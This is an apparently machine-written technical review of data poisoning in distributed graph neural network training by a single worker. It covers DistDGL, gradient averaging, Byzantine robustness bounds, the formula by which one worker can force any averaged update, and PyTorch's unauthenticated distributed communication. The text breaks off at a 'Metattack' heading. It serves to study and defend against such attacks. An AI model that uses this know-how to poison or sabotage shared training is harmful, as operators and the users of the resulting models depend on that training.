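# Poisoning of distributed graph neural network training by a single worker

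## How graph neural networks are trained on several machines, and what one worker controls

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data structured as a graph. A graph is a set of nodes, such as people, papers or bank accounts, and edges that link pairs of them. Companies use GNNs for recommendation, fraud detection and search. Their graphs can have billions of nodes, too many for one machine to hold comfortably, so engineers often split the graph and train on several machines at once. Each machine, or each GPU process on a machine, is a *worker*. Each worker computes on its own part of the graph, its *partition*, and the workers combine their results at every step so that they all have the same model.

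Because the workers' results are pooled, manipulating one worker's data (data poisoning) damages the shared result and, through it, the model on every other machine. *Disttack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack for this setting and describes it as the first of its kind. Very little other research deals with the setting directly, and most knowledge about defences comes from two neighbouring fields. Byzantine-robust learning studies distributed training in which some participants may misbehave in any way, and federated graph learning studies training by separate organisations that keep their data to themselves.

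### Message passing in a three-node graph

The usual task in this research is node classification. In Kipf and Welling (2016), *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, every node belongs to a class, the training data contain labels for only a few nodes, and the model has to predict the rest. One of their test graphs, Cora, has 2,708 scientific papers and 5,429 citation links. They trained on 20 labelled papers from each of seven classes, 140 in all.

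A GNN bases its prediction for a node partly on the nodes around it, through message passing. In each layer, the network computes a new value for every node by combining the node's current value with those of its neighbours.

In a graph of three bank accounts, A, B and C, one edge joins A and B and another joins B and C. Each account has one feature, the number of complaints against it, which is 0 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C. The first layer raises B's value because C is its neighbour, but A's value stays at 0. The second layer raises A's value too, because B's value now depends on C's. C's complaints therefore affect the prediction for A, even though no edge joins them. In general, a network with k layers uses information from nodes up to k edges away.

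Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is a standard version of this, and the one with which Zhang and colleagues explain their attack. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per node, holding the node's values at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the raw features. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, with extra 1s on the diagonal so that each node also counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of node degrees, the number of links at each node, including its link to itself. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and all nodes share them. $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

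A node's new value is a weighted sum of its own value and its neighbours' values, multiplied by the trainable weights and put through $\sigma$. The fixed weight between nodes $u$ and $v$ is $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is the degree, so a neighbour with many links counts for less.

The three accounts have degrees 2, 3 and 2. With both trainable weights set to 1, the first layer gives B the value $6/\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$, and the second gives A the value $2.45/\sqrt{6} = 1$.

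Training compares such outputs with the known labels and computes a gradient, which gives, for each trainable weight, how much the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Suppose A is the only labelled account, its correct output is 0, and the error is half the squared difference. The gradient for the second layer's weight is then 1. If C's complaints change from 6 to 12, A's output doubles to 2 and the gradient rises from 1 to 4, although A's feature, label and edges are unchanged. Real classifiers use another error function, but their gradients depend on neighbours in the same way. This dependence makes poisoning a graph different from poisoning a set of unrelated images, because the altered node need not be the labelled one.

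### Full-graph and mini-batch training

Kipf and Welling used full-graph training, running every iteration over the whole graph, which they considered viable as long as the data fit in memory. The benchmark graph ogbn-papers100M has 111 million nodes with 128 features each. At four bytes per number, the features alone take up about 57 GB, and training must also store intermediate values for every node and layer. *DistDGL* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2020) puts the memory requirement for graphs with billions of nodes in the terabytes.

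Mini-batch training works on small samples of the graph instead. The program picks some labelled nodes, called target nodes, and randomly samples up to a fixed number of neighbours for each. It then samples neighbours of those neighbours, and so on, with one round of sampling per layer. Zheng and colleagues used a three-layer model with limits of 15, 10 and 5, so a single target node could bring in up to 750 nodes three edges away. The model then computes predictions and a gradient for the target nodes only.

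Both full-graph and mini-batch training can run on several workers. In full-graph training, the workers have to exchange node values layer by layer. In mini-batch training, each worker processes its own samples, and the workers mainly exchange node features beforehand and gradients afterwards. In *Communication-free Sampling and 4D Hybrid Parallelism for Scalable Mini-batch GNN Training*, Wei, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite recent studies in which mini-batch training converged faster and reached higher accuracy, and they describe it as increasingly preferred in practice. Zhang and colleagues aimed their attack at mini-batch training because it had become the mainstream method.

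Training on a large graph does not always require a cluster. *GARDEN* (2026) trains on graphs with billions of edges on a single machine with several GPUs. Its workers are processes on one computer, so anyone who takes over the computer controls all of them. In this setting, there can be one bad worker among honest ones only if the problem is in the data.

### One synchronous training step in DistDGL

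DistDGL is the distributed-training component of the open-source Deep Graph Library (DGL). Zheng and colleagues designed it for mini-batch training on a cluster, and its structure is typical enough to serve as the example here.

The graph must be partitioned before training starts. DistDGL does this with METIS, an algorithm that divides a graph into parts of similar size while keeping the number of edges between parts as low as it can. An edge whose endpoints lie in different partitions is a *cut edge*. Fewer cut edges make training faster because less data has to travel over the network between machines. On a graph of 2.4 million products split across four machines, training was 2.14 times as fast with METIS partitions as with random ones. On ogbn-papers100M, the default version of METIS did much worse than random partitioning because its partitions were so uneven, and it regained its advantage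 only after Zheng and colleagues added constraints to balance them. These constraints balance the numbers of nodes and edges and the division into training and test nodes, but not the classes. Since linked nodes often share a class, workers can end up with quite different mixes of classes.

Suppose accounts A and B go to worker 1 and account C to worker 2. The edge between B and C is then a cut edge. Worker 1 still needs a record that C is B's neighbour, so it keeps a local copy of C, called a *halo node*. In DistDGL this copy covers only the graph structure, and C's features stay on worker 2.

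Training then repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, every worker first draws target nodes from its own partition and samples their neighbours. If the sampling reaches a node in another machine's partition, the worker sends that machine a request.

Next it collects the features of every node in the sample. DistDGL keeps features in a key-value store, a lookup service with one part on each machine. Most of what a worker needs is in its own memory, thanks to METIS, but by no means all. Niam, Kosar and Nine (2025), in *RapidGNN*, profiled a run on two machines with a graph of Reddit posts. For every batch of 1,000 target nodes, a worker needed the features of about 15,000 nodes on the other machine, some 34 MiB of data. (Manipulated features can travel this way too.)

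Once the worker has the features, it runs its copy of the model forwards to get predictions and backwards to get a gradient. Each worker does this separately on its own sample, so the workers' gradients differ at this point.

*Gradient synchronisation* brings them together. If there are $n$ workers, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the gradient of worker $i$ at step $t$, $\theta_t$ stands for all the trainable weights and $\eta$ is the step size, the update is

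$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_t^{(i)}$$

The *aggregator* is the rule that combines the workers' gradients into one update. In ordinary training, it is the plain mean of the gradients. PyTorch, the machine-learning framework usually used for this step, first copies one worker's state to all the others. Every worker then applies the same updates to its own copy of the model, so the copies stay identical. The procedure is synchronous, meaning that no worker can finish a step until every worker has contributed.

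Zheng and colleagues reported that a full pass over the training nodes of ogbn-papers100M took 13 seconds on 16 machines, and that the final accuracy was nearly the same as on a single machine.

Some GNNs learn a separate set of values, called an embedding, for each node, typically because the graph came without features. In DistDGL, a worker sends the gradients for these embeddings to the key-value store, which applies them without waiting for other workers. A bad worker's gradients for an embedding are therefore not diluted by averaging, as its gradients for other parameters are. The models in most published tests have no such embeddings, but production systems may.

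### A central server or all-reduce

Distributed training can average the workers' gradients in two ways. Most theory assumes a central server, and *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) also uses one. The server sends out the current model, each worker returns a gradient, and the server averages the gradients and updates the model. The workers never communicate with each other.

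The alternative to a parameter server is *all-reduce*, a communication routine in which the workers pass partial results among themselves until each has the sum or mean of all gradients. DistDGL uses all-reduce when it runs on PyTorch and parameter servers when it runs on the older frameworks TensorFlow and MXNet. According to *BAGUA* (2021), PyTorch and the similar system Horovod bundle many gradients into one all-reduce operation and start sending while the backward pass is still running. The amount of data grows with the size of the model, and *The Big Send-off* (2025) gives a figure of 4 GB per iteration for a model with a billion parameters. GNNs tend to be far smaller, and their network traffic consists mostly of node features.

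The difference matters more for security than for speed. A server receives $n$ separate gradients and can compare them before averaging. After an all-reduce, each worker holds only the total, and normally no machine has had all the individual gradients at once. Any defence that compares workers' gradients therefore has to change the all-reduce step, which adds communication.

### Systems in use in 2026

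DistDGL is still the usual point of reference, although support for it has declined. GraphStorm, Amazon's graph learning toolkit, uses DistDGL to train on partitioned DGL graphs. AMD maintains its own version of DGL for its GPUs (AMD, *DGL compatibility*, 2026). But NVIDIA announced the end of its ready-made DGL packages in *DGL Release 25.08* and advised users to move to PyG, the other large GNN library. At about the same time, NVIDIA stopped publishing the DGL add-on for RAPIDS, its collection of GPU software (RAPIDS, 2025).

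PyG's own distributed module, *torch_geometric.distributed*, worked much like DistDGL, with METIS partitions, halo nodes, requests for remote features and PyTorch's gradient averaging. It has not been maintained since version 2.7.0, and PyG's developers now direct users to NVIDIA's cuGraph. PyG's examples also cover Alibaba's GraphLearn-for-PyTorch.

Large companies often build their own training systems. *GiGL* (2025) is Snapchat's library for graphs with billions of nodes and edges, and it has contributed to more than 35 product launches there. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding credit fraud among users of Weixin Pay, a Chinese payment service. Its graph has billions of nodes and edges and changes daily. The system distributes nodes by random hashing, which takes little computation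 at that size, rather than with METIS. It then gives each worker copies of selected nodes from other partitions, mainly poorly connected ones, so that chains of evidence do not stop at a partition's border.

Wei and colleagues tested their new system, ScaleGNN, against DistDGL and three others. On 16 GPU units of the Frontier supercomputer, ScaleGNN reached 95% accuracy on the Reddit graph in 0.98 seconds, compared with 596 seconds for DistDGL. In ScaleGNN, a group of GPUs jointly holds the entire graph, rather than each worker having its own partition. Several such groups work in parallel, and gradients are averaged only between groups. The scenario of one worker with one bad partition fits DistDGL and similar systems well, but would need changes to apply to ScaleGNN.

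### What an attacker may control

A *poisoned worker* follows the training procedure correctly but on manipulated data, while a *Byzantine worker* may send any message, including an invented gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues make this distinction and point out that the Byzantine threat includes the poisoning threat, because a Byzantine worker could send any gradient that bad data could produce. They also distinguish a worker whose whole dataset an attacker can corrupt from one where the attacker can corrupt only a fraction. Out of $n$ workers, $f$ are bad, counting both kinds, and $f = 1$ in the attack on a single worker.

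In a graph, "data" means three things: the features of nodes, their labels, and the edges.

An attacker can control part of a worker's data without breaking into the machine. In the Weixin Pay graph, an edge appears whenever a user triggers a risk event such as a suspicious cash withdrawal. The people the model assesses therefore create some of its training data, and a fraudster can behave in ways meant to mislead it. Whether the misleading data ends up on one worker depends on how the graph is partitioned. METIS puts densely linked nodes together, so a ring of closely connected fake accounts would probably end up mostly on a single worker and could poison that worker's data. Random hashing would scatter the same ring across all workers, so each could be slightly contaminated. No experiment in these papers tests this difference, but it follows from how the two methods assign nodes.

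To control all of a worker's data, an attacker needs access to its files. DGL's *Advanced Graph Partitioning* shows one folder for each partition, with a file for node features and another for the graph structure. The operator copies each folder to the machine that will use it. Anyone who can write to that machine's disk can rewrite the partition without changing the training program. PyG lets users copy the partitions to every machine or keep them in a shared location. With a shared folder, the assumption of a single poisoned worker seems a bit artificial, since an attacker with write access could alter every partition and would have little reason to stop at one. Zhang and colleagues focus on a single worker because, they say, an attack on all of them is unrealistic. Their example is a fraudster who tampers with one machine to affect a whole cloud service. That is reasonable if each machine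 keeps its own data.

An attacker needs more access to control a worker's messages. They must either be able to run code on a compromised machine or be a participant who was dishonest from the start. Software and hardware faults can have the same effect without an attacker. Dishonest participants are a concern in collaborations where, for example, several banks each contribute a subgraph and run their own worker. Such a participant controls both its data and its messages. A company that runs DistDGL has no such partners, because it owns the graph and splits it among its own machines.

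In DistDGL, every worker has a complete copy of the model and can request the features of any node from the key-value store. It also receives the mean of all gradients at every step, so it can remove its own contribution and calculate the mean of the others. It does not see the other workers' individual gradients. This access makes doubtful the premise of an objection to the Byzantine model that Farhadkhani and colleagues discuss. The objection is that arbitrary behaviour is largely fictitious, because a real worker has only limited local information and cannot plan an optimal attack. Their own answer is that preparing for the stronger threat is less of a burden than one might expect.

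Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has the bluntest aim, which is to lower accuracy on node classification. That would suit a saboteur or a competitor.

A worker can also slow training. Bad data can produce gradients that pull the model the wrong way, so that it needs more steps. A Byzantine worker can cause delay more directly by responding late, because in synchronous training every worker waits for the slowest. PyTorch's developers also warn that if workers call all-reduce in mismatched order, the result can be wrong or the run can hang. A poisoned worker cannot deliberately stall or reorder its calls, because by definition it follows the training procedure.

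The third aim is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that makes the model give a chosen answer when a trigger pattern appears. This is surely the most attractive of the three aims for a fraudster, who would want the model to treat one particular pattern of links as harmless without lowering its overall accuracy, because a visible drop would make somebody investigate.

### What the frameworks assume about trust

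All this presupposes that one worker can be bad while the rest are safe from it. The software makes no such promise.

PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that the distributed features are intended only for internal communication and were not built for untrusted environments or networks. For performance reasons, the basic communication functions include no authorisation and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive without checks. According to the policy, anyone with access to the network can therefore run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch. The warning applies to the functions that average gradients and to those that PyG's distributed module used to fetch features from other machines.

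A dispute over a reported vulnerability shows that PyTorch's developers and distributors take the restriction to internal use seriously. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063*, an entry from the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a PyTorch function that can execute code hidden in an object it receives. Several parties disputed the entry and said this behaviour is intended in distributed computing. The maintainers of the Linux distribution Debian agreed, and Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* lists it as a non-issue because PyTorch's documentation allows only internal use.

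GNN tools are built on the same assumption and sometimes add to it. Under the setup instructions in GraphStorm's *Model Training and Inference on a Distributed Cluster*, users keep a wide range of ports open between machines for DistDGL and check the connection by logging in from one machine to another with the usual verification of the other machine's identity switched off. Whoever controls one worker in such a cluster can quite possibly log in to another.

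The same is true outside graph training. XGBoost is a popular library for decision trees, and its *Security disclosure* states that it was not designed to withstand untrusted data in pickle, a Python format that can carry executable code. The disclosure also tells users to make sure that nobody can tamper with what passes between workers. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, repeats PyTorch's warning.

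An attacker with full control of one machine in an ordinary cluster could do much more harm than poisoning would. With PyTorch's defaults, they could run code on the other workers, copy the whole graph, stop the training, or replace the finished model with their own. Some might still choose to poison the training with carefully perturbed edges for stealth, since a poisoned worker runs the correct program and leaves no foreign process for an administrator to find.

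Poisoning suits an attacker who can influence data but cannot run code, such as a fraudster who shapes the records, a data supplier, or an employee with write access to one partition's files. It also matters in collaborations between organisations, where a sensible operator would authenticate the workers and encrypt their communication. Those measures verify who sent a gradient and that nobody altered it in transit. A poisoned worker passes both checks because its gradient is authentic, even though it was computed from false data.

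## How one worker's gradient changes the shared model

A false gradient that passes those checks enters the mean with the same weight as each honest one. How much harm it does depends on the arithmetic of averaging and on what kinds of gradient the bad worker can produce.

### The arithmetic of the mean

Suppose one of $n$ workers is bad. Let $b$ be its gradient and $h$ the mean of the $n-1$ honest gradients. The mean over all workers is then

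$$\frac{(n-1)\,h + b}{n} = h + \frac{b-h}{n}$$

The bad worker therefore moves the update away from the honest mean by $1/n$ of the gap between the two gradients.

Suppose four workers train a model with a single weight, and the three honest workers each send a gradient of 1. If the fourth worker also sends 1, the mean is 1. If it sends 0, the mean is 0.75 and training continues at three quarters of its speed. If it sends −3, the mean is 0 and the model does not change. Any gradient below −3 reverses training. For example, a gradient of −7 gives a mean of −1, so all four machines take a full-sized step in the wrong direction.

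If each honest worker sends the gradient $h$, the bad one among $n$ workers has to send $-(n-1)h$ to cancel the others. On 16 machines, that gradient is 15 times as large as an honest one and points the opposite way. The size needed falls as the model improves, because honest gradients shrink. Once they have fallen to 0.1 in the four-worker example, −0.3 is enough to stop training. A bad gradient of constant size may therefore hardly matter in the first few epochs (passes over the training data) but still keep the model from getting as good as it otherwise would.

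Real gradients have many components, so direction matters as well as size. A small step along the mean lowers the honest workers' error as long as the mean is less than 90 degrees from $h$, which holds when $b \cdot h > -(n-1)\|h\|^2$. A bad gradient at right angles to $h$ preserves most of the progress but also moves the weights sideways by $\|b\|/n$ times the step size.

Zhang and colleagues write gradient synchronisation as a sum instead of a mean, which is the same as using the mean with a step size $n$ times as large. This scales up the honest gradients as much as the bad one, so the bad worker still needs to send $-(n-1)h$ to cancel the honest ones.

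A poisoned worker's gradient changes as the model's weights change during training. Suppose the honest workers' data fit best when the weight $\theta$ is 0, and the poisoned worker's data fit best when it is 8. With a squared error, each honest gradient is $\theta$ and the poisoned one is $\theta - 8$. With three honest workers and one poisoned worker, training settles where the average gradient is zero, at $\theta = 2$. Further training will not remove this error, because $\theta = 2$ minimizes the average loss across the four workers' datasets.

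### Any update the attacker wants

A Byzantine worker can do much more than cancel the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, considered every aggregator that multiplies each worker's gradient $V_i$ by a fixed non-zero number $\lambda_i$ and adds up the results. The mean is the case where every $\lambda_i$ is $1/n$. They proved that a single Byzantine worker can make such an aggregator output any vector $U$ at all. If the bad worker is number $n$, it sends

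$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i$$

The second term cancels the other workers' contributions, and the first sets the update to $U$. To force an update of 5 in the four-worker example, the fourth worker sends $4 \times 5 - 3 = 17$.

Changing the weights does not help. If an operator gave less weight to small partitions, for example, the bad worker would scale up its message to compensate. Only a weight of zero stops the worker, and to assign it the operator must already know which worker is bad. This result covers only linear rules, which is why most proposed defences use non-linear ones such as medians.

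To apply the formula exactly, the attacker has to know what the honest workers are sending, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. In an all-reduce, a worker normally learns the total only after it has contributed, but it can estimate what the others will send from the previous step's total. The counter-gradient attack in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) works this way. The attacker works out the others' combined gradient from the last change in the model, assumes it will be about the same this time, and sends whatever would bring the model closest to the attacker's target. In a test on handwritten digits with ten honest users, one attacker drove the shared model towards reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and so on. The attack failed under a variant of the training objective that limits the size of each user's gradient.

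### What a poisoned worker can send

A poisoned worker can only send a gradient that some dataset would produce at the current model, so an attacker cannot make it send an arbitrary value, even if that value would help the attack.

If the attacker can change only labels, this is a real restriction. In a standard classifier, the gradient for the last layer is the layer's input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. For each class, that difference always lies between −1 and 1. A false label can turn the gradient round, but its size still depends on the input. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into a bound for softmax regression, a classifier with one trainable layer. When features are non-negative and there are $K$ classes, a label-poisoned worker's gradient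 differs from the honest mean by at most

$$A \le 2\sqrt{K}\,\max_w \|\bar a_w\|$$

where $\bar a_w$ is the average feature vector of worker $w$. One such worker can therefore move the update by no more than $A/n$. Peng and colleagues also measured the gap in small neural networks trained on images, with one poisoned worker out of ten, and found that it stayed bounded there too.

An attacker who can rewrite features can raise the bound. In the three-account example, doubling one account's complaints quadrupled the gradient. Checking that features lie in a plausible range would only partly restore the limit in a GNN, because the input to the last layer also depends on which neighbours' values the network combines, and an attacker can change that by adding or removing edges.

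There are also gradient directions that no data can produce. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) point out in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that a 32 by 32 colour image has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical network, and that the network's non-linear functions further narrow the range of possible gradients.

A worker that holds a whole partition can adjust far more feature values than the model has weights. A two-layer GCN for the Reddit graph, with 602 features, 41 classes and a hidden layer of 128 values, has about 82,000 weights. A quarter of that graph contains about 58,000 nodes, and so about 35 million feature values. This does not guarantee that the attacker can produce every gradient.

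A Byzantine worker can also react to the model at every step, whereas an attacker who rewrites a partition on disk before training must commit to one dataset. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm recomputes its changes to the graph in every training iteration, which gives it an advantage that a fraudster with a few fake accounts would not have.

### When bad data can do as much as bad gradients

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in one setting, poisoning is no weaker than sending invented gradients, despite all these limits.

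The setting is personalised federated learning. Each user $i$ has a local model $\theta_i$ fitted to that user's own data $D_i$, and a shared global model $\rho$ ties the local models together. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i, D_i) + \lambda\sum_i \|\rho-\theta_i\|^2$$

The first sum measures how badly the local models fit their users' data, and the second penalises local models for being far from the global one. Users send the server only the gradient of their own penalty, which depends on the gap between $\rho$ and $\theta_i$.

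The theorem concerns an attacker who wants the global model to reach some target. If a gradient attack can achieve this with gradients that converge, then some dataset can bring the global model as close to the target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds.

The proof uses an intermediate attack in which the user reports a false local model. Suppose three honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1, and the attacker wants the global model to be 0. With $\lambda = 1/2$, each user's gradient is $\rho - \theta_i$. At $\rho = 0$ the honest gradients add up to −3, so the attacker has to send +3 to cancel them. A Byzantine user would send +3 directly, but a user whose local model is −3 sends the same gradient by following the rules, since $0-(-3)=3$. To get this local model from data, the attacker can make up many examples and label them as a model with the value −3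 would.

That last step works only if the system reliably learns models that match its users' data. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this property local PAC* learning, after "probably approximately correct". If a user supplies enough examples consistent with some model, that user's local model must, with high probability, be very close to it, whatever the other users supply. The theorem also assumes convex losses (bowl-shaped error functions, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck), a constant step size, and a penalty of the kind shown above or a close variant. They proved the learning guarantee for linear and logistic regression. In their digit experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples were enough for an effective attack against 60,000 honest ones.

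Several of these conditions fail in distributed GNN training. In DistDGL, every worker trains the same model, so an attacker has no local model to steer. A GNN with two or more trainable layers does not have a convex loss. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves its predictions unchanged, so the data cannot identify a single set of weights. The 2022 paper makes the same point about deep networks in general and exempts only the case where all layers except the last are fixed in advance. The proof also relies on adding as many examples as necessary, but a partition has a limited number of nodes, and their influence depends on their neighbours. The theorem therefore does not establish whether poisoning is weaker against a GNN.

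For non-convex networks, the evidence comes from experiments on images. Bouaziz and colleagues gave both kinds of attacker the current weights, some separate data of the same kind as the training set, and the ability to prepare a new contribution at every step. The poisoner first computed a malicious gradient and then searched for images that would produce a gradient close to it.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and combined gradients with the plain mean. When 1% of the contributions were malicious gradients, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. When 1% of the images were poisoned instead, the most effective attack made three of four runs diverge under ordinary gradient descent. Under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update, malicious gradients still made the network useless, but poisoned images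 never did. They conclude that poisoning can be as severe as a gradient attack but succeeds less often.

### Lost accuracy and lost time

The runs with Adam also show two separate kinds of damage, lower accuracy and slower training. Without an attack, the network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, after 4 epochs. When 10% of each batch consisted of images designed to reverse the gradient, the best accuracy was 63.6%, after 19 epochs. At 20%, it was 61.2%, after 34 epochs. The heavier attack therefore lowered the best accuracy by about six percentage points and multiplied the number of epochs needed to reach it by more than eight. The delay could well matter more than the lost accuracy to an operator who pays for computing by the hour.

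In the single-weight examples, a bad gradient of 0 among three gradients of 1 slows training without changing the weight the model converges to, while a poisoned dataset with its own best weight changes that weight. Real attacks usually do some of both, and a fixed training budget makes the two effects hard to tell apart. If the operator had stopped every run after 4 epochs, the whole delay would have shown up as lower accuracy.

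### What the best possible algorithm can guarantee

Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) calculate how much of each kind of damage is unavoidable. Their lower bounds assume that fewer than half of the workers are poisoned, and apply to any algorithm in which workers send messages based on gradients computed on their own data and a server combines the messages without knowing which $f$ of the $n$ workers are poisoned.

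The first bound is an error floor, which remains however long training runs. It is of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\zeta^2$ measures heterogeneity as an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean. The constant $\mu$ describes how steeply the error rises away from the best model.

A version of the four-worker example shows why the error has a floor. Three workers have data that fit best at a weight of 0, and the fourth has data that fit best at 6. If the fourth worker is poisoned, the right answer is 0. If the fourth is honest and one of the others is poisoned, the honest optima are 0, 0 and 6, and the right answer is 2. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and that answer will be wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

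The fourth worker can be farther away and still pass for honest when the honest workers differ more from one another. If they never differ by more than a little, a good algorithm can dismiss a worker at 6,000. If they all have the same data distribution, $\zeta$ is zero and the floor disappears. But workers with METIS partitions can have very different mixes of classes. *Bant* also describes an error term for differences between workers as unavoidable, and the term remains in the guarantee for the paper's own defence, which tests each gradient on data that the server trusts.

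The second bound concerns time. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the floor, the number of steps $T$ must be at least of order

$$\frac{1+f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu\varepsilon}+\frac{L}{\mu}\log\frac{Q_0}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ limits the random noise in each worker's gradient, $L$ limits how quickly gradients change as the weights change, and $Q_0$ is the error at the start. With no bad workers, the factor in front of the noise is $1/n$, the usual benefit of averaging $n$ independent measurements. With $f$ bad workers it is $(1+f)/n$. Bad workers can hide in the noise, because a server cannot tell a rare but genuine extreme value from one that a poisoned worker has made up.

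For a single bad worker, the factor doubles from $1/n$ to $2/n$. Training time does not necessarily double, because the second term does not depend on $f$ and both bounds leave out constants.

The constants are large in the matching upper bound, which Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for an algorithm that combines momentum (a running average of each worker's gradients) with a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values. That algorithm achieves the same error floor up to a constant, even against Byzantine workers. Its guaranteed noise term is proportional to

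$$\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)+\frac{1}{n-f}$$

With 16 workers this comes to 0.0625 when $f=0$ and about 0.53 when $f=1$, so the guarantee gets more than eight times worse. The upper bound on the number of steps also contains an extra factor $L/\mu$, so it matches the lower bound only if $L/\mu$ stays below a fixed constant. The authors conjecture that the extra factor is necessary.

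The upper bound does not apply to the plain mean, which a worker at 6,000 would move to 1,500 in the example. A guarantee for the mean needs some limit on the bad gradient. Peng and colleagues provide such a guarantee for poisoned labels. If the bad gradient stays within $A$ of the honest mean, the squared gradient that remains after long training is of order $(f/n)^2A^2$. With one bad worker, this is the square of $A/n$, the largest shift that worker can cause in a single update.

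The 2024 paper also considers corruption spread across all workers. If $b$ of the $m$ data points on every worker are bad, in addition to $f$ fully poisoned workers, the unavoidable error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f\,\zeta^2}{n}+\frac{b\,\sigma^2}{m}\right)$$

The damage from corruption concentrated on one worker thus scales with the differences between workers, while the damage from scattered corruption scales with the variation within each worker. METIS would probably keep the ring of fake accounts together, whereas random hashing would scatter it. METIS partitions would also tend to have large differences between workers and less variation within them, so the ring would probably do more damage under METIS. Nobody appears to have tested this on a graph.

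These results rest on assumptions that a GNN may not satisfy. Gradients must change smoothly with the weights, gradient noise and heterogeneity must be bounded, and the honest workers' average loss must meet the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\|\nabla Q\|^2 \ge 2\mu(Q-Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ is the lowest possible loss. This condition rules out flat regions where training could stall far from the optimum. Some non-convex functions satisfy it, but the paper does not show that GNNs do. The theory also assumes that honest workers compute on clean data, but a DistDGL worker may fetch features from the poisoned machine.

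Under the 2024 bounds, poisoned and Byzantine workers appear equally harmful, at least for the best algorithms. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) show in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that this similarity does not extend to generalisation, or how well performance on the training data carries over to new data. They point out that the earlier analysis lets honest workers draw fresh examples at every step, and they instead study fixed local datasets, which is closer to the situation of a worker with a partition on disk.

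Boudou and colleagues measured how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes. For convex losses and a particular robust aggregator, poisoning adds instability of order $f/(n-f)$. For Byzantine workers, their upper bound is of order $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$ when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. With one bad worker in 16, these are about 0.07 and 0.26, ignoring constants. Poisoned workers do less damage because their gradients still come from a smooth loss function and their data cannot change in response to what other workers send.

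The gap has been proved when at least a third of the workers are Byzantine. Below that, the only evidence comes from simulations of a simple one-weight problem with 15 workers, in which Byzantine workers did more harm at every number tested, from one to seven. For a single bad worker in a large cluster, it is still unknown whether the difference is a constant factor or grows with the number of machines.

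## How an attack on one worker's subgraph is constructed

An attacker who controls only data has to find changes to nodes and edges that produce a harmful gradient, and there are far too many possible changes to try them all. Researchers studied this search on single machines for years before anyone applied it to distributed training, and most of Disttack's components come from that work.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

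Let $G$ be the original graph and $G'$ a changed version of it. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write the attacker's task as

$$\min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{atk}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G')\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{train}\left(f_{\theta}(G')\right)$$

Here $f_\theta(G')$ is the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on the changed graph, and $\Phi(G)$ is the set of permitted changes, usually limited by a maximum number of added or removed edges. The attacker chooses the graph in the upper level, and the victim fits the weights to it by ordinary training in the lower level, on the right. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ is low when the trained model does badly, and its simplest version is the negative of the training error.

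The two levels can't be solved separately, because every change to the graph also changes the weights that training produces. In an evasion attack, the weights are already fixed and the attacker changes only the input. In *Poisoning × Evasion*, Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023) call poisoning harder than evasion.

The search space is enormous even for a small graph. Cora-ML, a citation graph Zügner and Günnemann used in their tests, has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. A budget of 5% of the links allows 399 changes, and each change can add or remove a link between any of 3.9 million pairs of papers. A link is either present or absent, so the attacker can't adjust it in small steps like a weight.

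Most of this research deals with edges. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks on graph labels as underexplored, and Disttack also leaves labels unchanged.

### Metattack

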